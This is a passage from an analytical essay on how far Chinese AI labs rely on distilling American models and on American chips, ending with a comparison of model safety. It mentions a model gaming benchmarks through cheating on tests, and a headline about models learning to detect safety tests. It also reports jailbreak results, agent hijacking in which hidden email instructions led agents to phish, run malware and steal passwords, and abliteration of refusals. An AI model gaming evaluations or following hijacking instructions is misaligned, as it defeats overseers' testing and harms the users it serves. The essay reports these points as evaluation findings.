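The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But at least eight of the 12 came out after R1, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, after the period the agencies describe. The agencies may be using the names loosely to include later versions, such as R1's May 2025 update and V3.1. That would fit the list better, but the eight later models still couldn't have been used to train the original R1 and V3.

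The agencies also call V3's reported $5.6 million cost "misleading" because it leaves out the data DeepSeek took. Buying that data would not have cost much. Distilling a model like R1 takes about four billion tokens, which would cost $60,000 at Anthropic's price for Claude Sonnet 4.5, $15 per million output tokens. That is about 1% of the reported cost. The omission is large only if the data's cost includes some of what the American labs spent developing their models.

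Whether 150,000 exchanges is a lot depends on which part of the training one compares it with.

| What DeepSeek used to make V3 and R1 | Size | 150,000 exchanges as a proportion |
|---|---|---|
| V3's pretraining text | 14.8 trillion tokens | About 0.008% |
| Answers R1-Zero wrote during reinforcement learning | 5.3 million | 3% |
| Examples in R1's main fine-tuning set | About 800,000 | 19% |
| Checkable problems for R1's reinforcement learning | About 80,000 | Almost twice as many |
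| Comparisons used to train the network that scored helpfulness | 66,000 | More than twice as many |

The first row depends on an estimate of how long an exchange is. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax could have got 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges, or about 7,700 each. At that length, DeepSeek's exchanges would contain a little over a billion tokens, which is tiny compared with V3's pretraining text but about a quarter of what it takes to distil R1. Moonshot's would contain 26 billion and Alibaba's more than 200 billion. These figures are rough because a request to grade an answer is probably much shorter than a long programming session.

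The bottom rows show why a small amount of data can matter. If DeepSeek had used all its exchanges to have Claude write problems, it would have had more than it needed for R1's reinforcement learning. If it had used them all for grading, it could have trained a scoring network like R1's, which was trained on V3's judgments. But DeepSeek might have learned little from the exchanges, since some could have been tests, ordinary programming help or experiments that produced nothing useful. Latent Space's notes to a discussion of Anthropic's report point out that it is hard to tell from traffic alone whether a customer means to train on the replies, and that the strongest model may be a poor teacher.

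So the agencies have weak grounds for inferring the campaigns' importance from their scale. The tens of millions of exchanges show that Chinese labs thought the data was worth having, but at these prices even data that helped only a little would be worth having.

The timing doesn't fit the agencies' account very well either. Using a chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index, SCSP puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 26 points in September 2023, about three in January 2025 and about nine in November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from late 2024 at the earliest, so most of the catching up came before the copying they describe, and the gap widened during the first year of it. But earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and because American labs sped up in 2025, Chinese labs might have fallen even further behind without distillation. SCSP warns that "Convergence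 does not establish causation" and that benchmarks can't separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of copying.

### How much is copying worth?

Epoch AI has made the most careful attempt to answer this question. It notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, and asks whether distillation could make up the difference.

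Models distilled from R1 did as well at mathematics as models with many times more pretraining compute, but the saving was far smaller on graduate-level science. Broader evidence suggests a saving somewhere in between. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit on the saving from distillation, because the developers made other improvements too. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini, one of the small models OpenAI distils from its large ones, only about 56% of the time. From this evidence, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a lab get close to the frontier with several times less compute, but not ten times less.

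We can roughly convert a saving in compute into a saving in time. If costs fall fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, a lab with a tenth of the leader's budget will be 20 months behind. If copying cuts that lab's costs by a factor of *s*, its effective disadvantage shrinks from 10 to 10/*s*, and its lag becomes log(10/*s*) / log 4 years.

| Compute saved by copying | Disadvantage that remains | Lag |
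|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 20 months |
| 2 times | 5 times | 14 months |
| 3 times | 3.3 times | 10 months |
| 5 times | 2 times | 6 months |

Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, which would fit distillation cutting the compute they need by a factor of four to five. By this estimate, they would have been about a year further behind without distillation. That is probably too much, because the estimate attributes everything that keeps Chinese labs close to distillation, including their own inventions and ideas they picked up in other ways, and because some of them have more than a tenth of an American rival's compute.

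Kimi K3 provides a separate check on this. *On Kimi K3*, an essay thezvi published just after the model's release in July 2026, put it about six months behind the best closed models overall. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought its pretraining was about eight months behind. If both are right, its later training made up about two months, only partly through copying. That may understate copying's effect, since pretraining text can also contain American models' outputs. Neither method is precise, but together they suggest that copying has saved Chinese labs between a month or two and a year.

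The dates also limit what Moonshot could have copied. The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. But Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, and K3's training text reportedly ends in early 2026. So Fable 5 could have influenced little more than the last few weeks of training.

Gavin Leech, an independent AI researcher, tried to put percentages on what thezvi calls K3's "outsized benchmark gains", the amount by which its scores were surprisingly good. His guess doesn't cover K3's abilities as a whole.

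| Source of K3's surprisingly high scores | Share |
|---|---|
| Training aimed at benchmarks | 25% |
| Training aimed at common uses, with shallow generalisation | 20% |
| Cheating on tests and exploiting how they are scored | 20% |
| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
| Innovations that Western labs didn't already have | 10% |
| Real gains on unfamiliar tasks | 10% |

Of the 15%, Leech attributes three points to imitating Claude's outputs, five to synthetic data that Moonshot made and frontier models graded, and seven to using frontier models to choose among K3's attempts. So 12 of the 15 points come from using American models as graders. If that is right, American labs wouldn't prevent most of the benefit by hiding their models' reasoning, because a grader only has to give a score.

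These are one person's guesses, and he published them within days of K3's release. *America First*, an essay by mtslive, uses them to ask whether American labs could slow everyone down by slowing themselves, though mtslive admits that the argument is speculation. The essay proposes measuring what proportion of each foreign release derives from American models, but nobody seems to have done so yet.

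K3 also has some habits that suggest copying. One user found that it called itself Claude about one time in ten, and others thought its reasoning followed Claude's patterns. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because K3 could have learned these habits from the web, which is now full of text by Claude. A more interesting clue is that K3 was poor at hacking for a model so good at programming. Moonshot may have had little hacking work to copy, because Claude refuses most hacking requests. But Moonshot might instead have left hacking out of the training data, and some of the users who noticed the weakness attributed it to poor complex reasoning.

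### The case that the best Chinese labs no longer depend on copying

Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI by then, thought K3 was too good for distillation to explain. OpenAI had spent the year accusing Chinese companies of distillation, so he had an incentive to say the opposite. thezvi agreed that copying from Claude was clearly a factor but "nothing close to the whole story". K3's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend, and the model was far larger than its predecessor, so most of its improvement doesn't need a special explanation.

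Moonshot claims that changes to K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability. If that figure is accurate, the gain is about as large as the one Epoch AI attributes to distillation. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs had made attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate each piece of text to the rest, about ten times as efficient. He thinks they found ways to do this because they were short of compute.

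These arguments show that the best Chinese labs do a lot for themselves, but not that they would do as well without American models. An inventive lab can still save months by having Claude grade its model's attempts. In April 2026, Epoch AI also doubted that labs with little compute invent new methods faster than labs with a lot of it, because testing ideas takes so many chips.

Experts remain unsure how much Chinese progress comes from American models. Lambert agrees with Epoch AI that data on MiniMax's scale could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of a model's training, though he doesn't think it can replace reinforcement learning. One main topic of his debate with Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads Epoch AI's insights team, was whether distillation explains the US-China gap. Lambert (2026) introduces that conversation, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*,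 by stressing how uncertain both of them are about where AI is heading.

The evidence suggests that copying American models now saves Chinese labs some months, but that they would still be serious competitors without it. Copying probably did little for R1's reasoning. It has become more useful since, as Chinese labs have turned to agentic work, where good examples are rare and many tasks have no simple answer that a program can check.

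### Ideas that spread without distillation

Chinese labs also learn from American ones in ways that no provider can detect in its traffic. The most important may be finding out that something is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has made a breakthrough, others know that the effort is worthwhile. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, with little public information about it.

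Reasoning models spread even faster, partly because they took so little training. The 2,048 chips used to train V3 could have done all of R1's training in about three days. A new pretraining method takes longer to copy, even for a lab that understands it immediately, because the training run alone may last three months.

American and Chinese labs learn from each other's research papers. American labs developed modern language models built on the Transformer, the scaling laws that relate performance to compute, and the first reasoning models. DeepSeek published its methods for compressing keys and values and for reinforcement learning, and mtslive notes that several Chinese techniques have become central to American models. Sun thought almost all the reinforcement learning research on language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. Lambert finds that the recipe for Microsoft's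 MAI-Thinking-1 is closer to R1's than to DeepSeek V4's. Microsoft trained specialist models with reinforcement learning, then trained one model on their reasoning traces.

People also move between the labs, mostly to America's advantage. According to Epoch AI, the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

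Prominent American developers also now build products directly on Chinese open models, Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that in the work Larridin tracks, Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the price of American models.

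Chinese labs' dependence on American models is less secure than American companies' dependence on Chinese ones. An American company that has downloaded a Chinese model's weights can keep using them even if the developer closes, but a Chinese lab that wants a newer Claude to grade its model's work needs Anthropic to build one and must then find a way to use it.

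## How much does Chinese progress depend on American chips?

A Chinese lab that copies an American model still needs chips to train its own, and so far Chinese labs have mostly trained their best models on chips designed by the American company Nvidia. DeepSeek used them for V3 and R1, and the White House says Moonshot used them for Kimi K3. If Washington cut off that supply, Chinese labs would presumably take longer to replace an American lab that stopped building. The delay would depend on what chips Chinese factories can make and how far good engineering can make up for a shortage.

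### The chips behind V3

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia designed to fit American export rules. The first rules, in October 2022, restricted chips that were very powerful and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's best chip at the time, the H100, exceeded both limits. Nvidia slowed the chip's links to 400 gigabytes a second, kept its speed at AI arithmetic the same, and sold this version to China as the H800.

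That lasted until October 2023, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new rules restricted chips based on their arithmetic speed, even if their links to other chips were slow, which ended sales of the H800. Nvidia then made the H20, which is slower at arithmetic but has fast links and more memory than the H100.

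| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 989 | 148 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 80 | 96 |
| Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | 3,350 | 3,350 | 4,000 |
| Links to other chips (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 400 | 900 |
| Legal to sell to China | Never without a licence | Until October 2023 | Freely until April 2025, then only with a licence |

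DeepSeek's engineers could work around the H800's slow links in software, but nobody can make up for a shortage of computing power in the same way. Matching the raw computing power of V3's cluster would take nearly 14,000 H20s.

### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

The figure of 50,000 chips became famous in January 2025, when Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said in a television interview that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s. He offered no evidence. A week later, SemiAnalysis published a more careful estimate that DeepSeek and its parent fund had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes all three chips in the table. The estimate was roughly 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s.

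By that breakdown, the fleet could do about as much arithmetic as 24,500 H100s, or about half of Wang's figure of 50,000. An H20 does about 15% as much arithmetic as an H100, so the 30,000 H20s were equivalent to about 4,500 H100s.

Whether DeepSeek has H100s is disputed, because it could not have imported them legally. Nvidia said in January 2025 that DeepSeek had used chips that fully complied with export controls. In June, after an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s, Nvidia replied that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying so. DeepSeek has disclosed the H800s it used for V3 and R1, and some older A100s it used for early experiments, but not how many chips it has in total.

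The total number of chips DeepSeek has matters less for V3 than the debate over it suggests. V3's training cluster would have been only 4% of an estimated fleet of 50,000 chips, all of them Nvidia's, so DeepSeek could have trained V3 on legal H800s whether or not it had smuggled H100s elsewhere. The rest of the fleet matters more for research and for serving users.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was chip bans, not money. Moonshot seems to be in a similar position. *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot was considering a $5 billion share sale with help from Western banks, which the export controls allow because they restrict chips but not capital.

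### Buying, smuggling and renting

American policy on chip sales to China has changed direction several times since R1. The Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, which stopped sales, and agreed in July to let them resume. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the rules further by replacing a presumption of refusal for H200 licences with case-by-case review. The H200 is as fast as the H100 at arithmetic and has much more memory, so the government was now willing to consider allowing sales of a better chip than the H100, which it had banned from sale to China in 2022.

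The conditions were strict. For each chip, a company could ship China at most half as many units as it had shipped to American customers. An American laboratory had to test every shipment, and the exporter had to list any Chinese companies that would use the chips remotely.

On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company would no longer ship licensed Hopper products to China, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) ("Nvidia stops selling H200 chips to China; third-quarter results beat expectations"). Nvidia can afford to stop because it expects $130 billion of revenue in the next quarter with no sales of data-centre processors to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of its official filing.

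Smuggling has supplied some of the chips Chinese companies could not buy. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper arguing for tighter controls, cites federal charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others, who are accused of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If the servers cost $40,000 per chip, they would contain more than 60,000 chips, which is more than DeepSeek's fleet. Amodei thought a company could hide $1 billion of purchases but not $10 billion, and this case, which prosecutors detected, falls between the two.

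Renting was easier and, until recently, mostly legal. American law controlled where chips were sent but not who used them remotely, so a Chinese company could rent banned chips in a third country. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their leading models this way in Southeast Asia. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, repeats the White House's statement that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

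McGuire wants to cut Chinese labs off from American compute, and Anthropic competes with them, so neither is neutral. But Moonshot's plans fit their account. Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, reports that the company was seeking more of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to train a much larger successor to K3. It would have little reason to seek them if it could manage with Chinese chips.

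### The rule of November 2026

The US government moved against chip rentals on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the rule. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to Chinese-owned companies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though it exempts many American-owned buyers there.

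The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which one gets by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The limit is therefore

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ H100s}$$

or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. V3's cluster was 2.7 times over this limit. A Chinese lab that rented 760 H100s could still repeat V3's training in about five months, or R1's additional training in eight days, but models on the scale of Kimi K3 presumably need far more.

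The rule counts data centres together if they operate as one system, so an operator can't avoid it just by splitting a cluster between two buildings. A Chinese company might still rent small amounts of computing power from many separate operators. This would be reasonable for serving customers but would work poorly for training a large model, because the chips used in training must communicate constantly.

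The rule will also take time to have an effect. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence from the bureau, and those that continue without one risk losing future chip supplies. The bureau is taking public comments until January. Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's claims about the legality of past arrangements "contestable".

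Chinese companies already expect delays. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), people familiar with Moonshot say it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly three trillion parameters, in November. One person blamed the model's delay partly on American labs' defences against distillation and said the new chip rule could push the launch into 2027.

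These forecasts are anonymous, and Moonshot's describes the worst case, but the larger companies have spoken publicly. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent announced a delay to its next model and that Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly for a year. An analyst at Counterpoint Research blamed the chip controls. People who declared the controls a failure in early 2025 would not have predicted these slowdowns.

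Moonshot's expectation can be used to roughly estimate the effect on the lag. At the pace scaling01 estimated, Moonshot gained about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in each six-month cycle. If each release took a year but still added seven points, Moonshot would need 12 months instead of six to close a seven-point gap. That probably overstates the effect, because a model released after a year would include a year's worth of new ideas.

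### What Huawei can supply

Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). V4.1 Flash is a small model, but it is popular enough that this is real commercial work.

Huawei struggles to make enough chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Huawei's chips also use more electricity for the same work, but China can supply it. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), Chhabra told a Senate subcommittee on Anthropic's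 behalf that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as America did.

China's position looks worse in national chip production than it does at Horinger. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much total compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that Huawei will make less, since the percentage would also halve if Nvidia doubled its output and Huawei's stayed the same.

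Anthropic's figures are hard to reconcile. Chhabra said that the best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that America probably made about a hundred times as many. That would put China's output of computing power at about 0.25% of America's. To reach 4% of Nvidia's compute with chips a quarter as good, Huawei would have to make about one chip for every six of Nvidia's. The 4% figure is more believable because it comes from specific production plans, while Chhabra was giving only an order of magnitude.

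Even with 4% of Nvidia's output, Huawei can probably supply enough chips for Chinese labs to train many models as large as V3. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October, and 4% of that is $4.3 billion, about a hundred times what V3's cluster would have cost at Amodei's price of $20,000 a chip. Huawei's output is still small compared with what American labs are now buying.

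The percentages also omit chips on both sides. Google and Amazon make their own, which increases the American advantage. China has other chipmakers, and the Nvidia chips it has already bought or smuggled will keep working for years. The 2% covers only new supply from one company, so it doesn't measure all the chips Chinese labs will have in 2027.

### Training a model and serving it

Chips suited to serving a model may be poor at training it. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that exchange data constantly for weeks or months, and one that fails or falls behind can delay all the others. When serving a model, a company can process each customer's question separately, so it can spread the work across many sites and different kinds of chip.

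Serving also depends more on memory. To write each new token, V3 has to read about 37 billion parameters, and the chips often spend more time fetching those numbers than doing arithmetic with them. The H20 does well on memory. At one byte per parameter, V3 takes up 671 gigabytes. A standard server with eight H20s has 768 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the whole model, while one with eight H100s has only 640.

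DeepSeek seems to have run into the same division between training and serving with Huawei's chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train R1's successor on Ascend chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia for training while using Huawei's chips to serve the model. Those were earlier Ascends, and Huawei may have fixed some of the problems since, but DeepSeek's announcement about the Ascend 950 is also about serving.

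Domestic chips can help Chinese labs build better models without ever running the main training job. During reinforcement learning, a model writes millions of practice answers, which is much the same work as serving customers, so chips that are good only at serving can do part of the training. Each Huawei chip that takes over serving DeepSeek's customers also frees some Nvidia capacity for research.

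Serving the largest models remains difficult. McGuire points out that Kimi K3 is too big to run on an ordinary computer and needs advanced cloud chips, almost all of which American companies make. Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens for it, more than OpenAI and Anthropic charged for some versions of their leading models. Anyone can download K3, but a Chinese company would need many chips to offer it to tens of millions of an American lab's former customers.

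### Can efficiency make up for the shortage?

One argument against export controls is that they make Chinese labs more inventive. Epoch AI takes this argument seriously in its essay on labs with little compute. A lab that is short of chips has good reason to try risky methods that might greatly reduce the number it needs, while a lab running a huge training job may stick to proven methods because failure would be so expensive. V3's engineering looks like an example, as does GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that Z.ai released in November and says performs like one with two or three trillion.

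Anthropic answers that better methods multiply compute and can't substitute for it. The idea is easier to see with a formula. If *C* is a lab's compute and *A* is how efficiently it uses it, its effective compute is

$$E = A \times C$$

Suppose an American lab has 100 units of compute, a Chinese lab has 10, and both start with an efficiency of 1. The Chinese lab then invents a method that triples its efficiency, which raises its effective compute to 30. If the American lab adopts the same method, its effective compute rises to 300, again ten times the Chinese lab's. To close the gap permanently, the Chinese lab would have to find efficiency gains that the American lab couldn't use.

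Epoch AI makes the same point and finds little reason to expect such savings. Chinese labs publish many of their methods, so American labs can adopt them quickly. Some inventions, such as the Transformer, favour the richer lab because they save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. Distillation is an exception because it mainly helps the lab that is behind. But Anthropic notes that copying takes compute too, so a lab that loses its chips will also get less out of the data it has copied.

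The record since 2022 gives the inventiveness argument only modest support. In his July 2024 interview, nearly two years after the controls began, Liang estimated that Chinese labs needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same results. V3 came out five months later and was far cheaper to train than Meta's best open model, so DeepSeek had evidently improved a lot. But DeepSeek still wanted more chips, and Z.ai is still trying to train its three-trillion-parameter model even though it claims that GLM-5.4 performs as well as models of that size.

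Efficiency replaces compute if the goal is a fixed level of capability, because a lab with few chips can wait until that level takes less compute to reach. If the compute required falls fourfold each year, as Amodei guesses, each estimate of the compute gap implies a lag. The last column assumes that copying American models cuts the compute Chinese labs need by a factor of four, which shortens each lag by exactly a year. A saving of about that size would explain the measured lag.

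| American advantage in compute | Where the figure comes from | Lag without copying | Lag with copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Epoch AI's rough figure for labs with little compute | 20 months | 8 months |
| 11 times | A study Anthropic cites, assuming tighter controls | 21 months | 9 months |
| 14 times | Colossus 2 compared with Horinger | 23 months | 11 months |
| 25 times | Nvidia compared with Huawei, 2026 | 28 months | 16 months |
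| 50 times | Nvidia compared with Huawei, 2027 | 34 months | 22 months |

The bottom rows describe a China with no foreign chips, old or new, which is unlikely any time soon. They also assume that Chinese labs learn about every new method immediately and that the leading lab in each country gets the same share of that country's chips. Anthropic predicts that America could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it cut off both chips and copying, but it is also arguing for those policies. The third column suggests that the upper end of that range is plausible.

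### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

The other argument against controls is that they push China to build its own chip industry sooner. They have certainly given Huawei customers. DeepSeek has rewritten its software for Huawei's Ascend chips, which it would have had little reason to do if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted. That work also makes it easier for DeepSeek to use Huawei's later chips.

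Huawei is limited by supply rather than demand, though. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints very fine circuits with short-wavelength light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines, and it can't sell them to China. Anthropic says Chinese companies also can't yet make large quantities of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. It points out that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips years before the controls, so much of this effort would have happened anyway. The American controls cover chipmaking equipment as well as chips, so they restrict Huawei's supply while increasing demand for its chips.

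In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years and might widen as American companies finished data centres with millions of chips. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Z.ai, had said it might already be widening. American labs could also use their extra compute to run more AI systems on their own research, which would increase their lead even if the compute gap stayed the same.

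Epoch AI was much less sure about the longer run, when China would have had more time to expand its chip production and the American rules might have changed again. Alibaba expects the squeeze to be temporary and told investors that its cloud growth would return to its previous pace in 2028.

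## Would a Chinese replacement be less safe than the American lab it replaced?

If the lab that ends a delay is careless, its system can add enough risk to cancel the delay's benefit. In the example of Alder and Cedar, a six-month delay would make the world safer only if Cedar's system added less than 1.5 points of risk. Nobody can measure this added risk for a real lab, but researchers can measure how readily a model helps someone who wants to do harm and, less reliably, how it behaves when nobody has asked it to do anything wrong.

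### Tests of misuse

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but some users write prompts, called **jailbreaks**, to make the models answer anyway. Soon after R1 came out, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 of them. Fortune (2025) reported that all 50 worked on R1, while 26% worked on OpenAI's o1-preview. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, a comparison from January 2025, found that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe answers as o3-mini, often in more detail.

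The best-known figures come from a US government report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), which covers three DeepSeek models and four American ones. The most secure of the three DeepSeek models, the May 2025 update of R1 (R1-0528), complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

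CAISI also tested **agent hijacking**, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents based on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. American models can also be hijacked. In a later public contest that CAISI described, attackers hijacked all 13 frontier models at least once.

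CAISI carried out the evaluation under President Trump's AI Action Plan, and the Commerce Secretary announced it as proof that "American AI dominates", which is a reason to be wary of the government's framing. But a gap between 94% and 8% is too large for framing to explain, and the earlier tests had pointed the same way.

DeepSeek published its own safety evaluation with the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1*. Its researchers used six public benchmarks and a set of in-house tests, and also tried jailbreaks and several languages. They tested R1 with and without the "risk control system", a layer of protection that DeepSeek runs on its own service. They rated R1 alone as moderately safe, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and safer with the system on. DeepSeek had an obvious interest in a good result, and that version of GPT-4o was old by then. The risk control system also doesn't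 protect people who download the weights and run R1 themselves.

Later Chinese models did better on some of these tests. In July 2026, CAISI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 30 requests for help with plainly malicious hacking, then repeated them using the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to write new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American models.

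GLM-5.2 was much less cautious when a request did not sound malicious. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved turning a known flaw in browser software into a working attack, and it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models did.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 also did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so a real network would usually be harder to attack. Still, weak safeguards will matter more as such models get better at hacking.

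### How much of the difference comes from training?

In the GLM-5.2 tests, CAISI ran the American models with the filters their developers provide to the public, but it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any protection Z.ai might add to its service. This is the right comparison for someone who downloads the model, but it may overstate the difference in safety for someone who uses Z.ai's website.

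Some of the difference does come from training. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how R1 reasons, attributes the model's harmful answers partly to a lack of extensive safety training. It also reports some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3, although DeepSeek built both on the same base. So DeepSeek apparently made the model less safe while teaching it to reason.

GLM-5.2's better results suggest that a lab can fix this kind of weakness fairly quickly if it wants to. A lab taking over an American competitor's business customers would also have a commercial reason to fix it, because companies don't want agents that strangers can hijack.

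### What open weights change

Better training helps much less once a developer publishes the weights. Anyone with enough computing power can train the model further to undo its refusals, or remove the refusal behaviour directly with a technique called abliteration. CAISI did not test altered models, and it warns that its results show only how easily the models can be misused through prompting. An article from CTC at West Point, a terrorism research centre, describes an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on abliterated models.

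The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or the motive to do this, so the worry is mainly about determined attackers. These attackers can also study an open model to find flaws in similar closed ones. *Thoughtology* reports that jailbreaks written with R1 worked on small models from Google and Meta.

A company that keeps its weights private can monitor how people use the model, block users or withdraw the model. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release. No government could suspend a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. In *Import AI 465*, a newsletter about Moonshot's K3, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) argues that most ideas about AI safety assume a small number of companies control access to powerful models, and that this assumption fails when weights of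 K3's quality are open. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

OpenAI and Meta have published weights too, and users can alter those just as easily, so none of this is specific to China. An American lab's departure wouldn't create the problem either, because a criminal can already download K3 while Anthropic is operating. The added danger would come from a Chinese lab publishing a more capable model than it otherwise would have, or publishing it sooner.

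DeepSeek's new policy deals with this directly. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek publishes AI risk policy; its strongest models face stricter review before open release"), describes the rules the company published on 3 December. DeepSeek will test every model it plans to open without the protections of its online service, for help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons, for harmful manipulation, and for loss of control. It then sorts the model into one of three levels in each area:

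| Level | Capability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Pass the relevant safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval, and evidence of an ample margin below DeepSeek's limits on risk |

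The lowest level relies on a replacement argument, since DeepSeek assumes that releasing a model adds little danger if people can already download a better one. This is sensible for one release, but if every lab reasons this way, each new open model makes the next one easier to approve. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from its own staff. The policy is too new for anyone to know whether DeepSeek will ever hold back a model because of it.

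### What Chinese law and the government require

China regulates AI, but mostly to control content. Companies must label AI-generated material and report incidents, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) praised some of the resulting practices. China also has a national safety standard for generative AI services. An enforcement campaign that began in April 2026 dealt mainly with deepfakes, fraud and disinformation, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the country's AI safety association as more a platform for international engagement than a supervisor.

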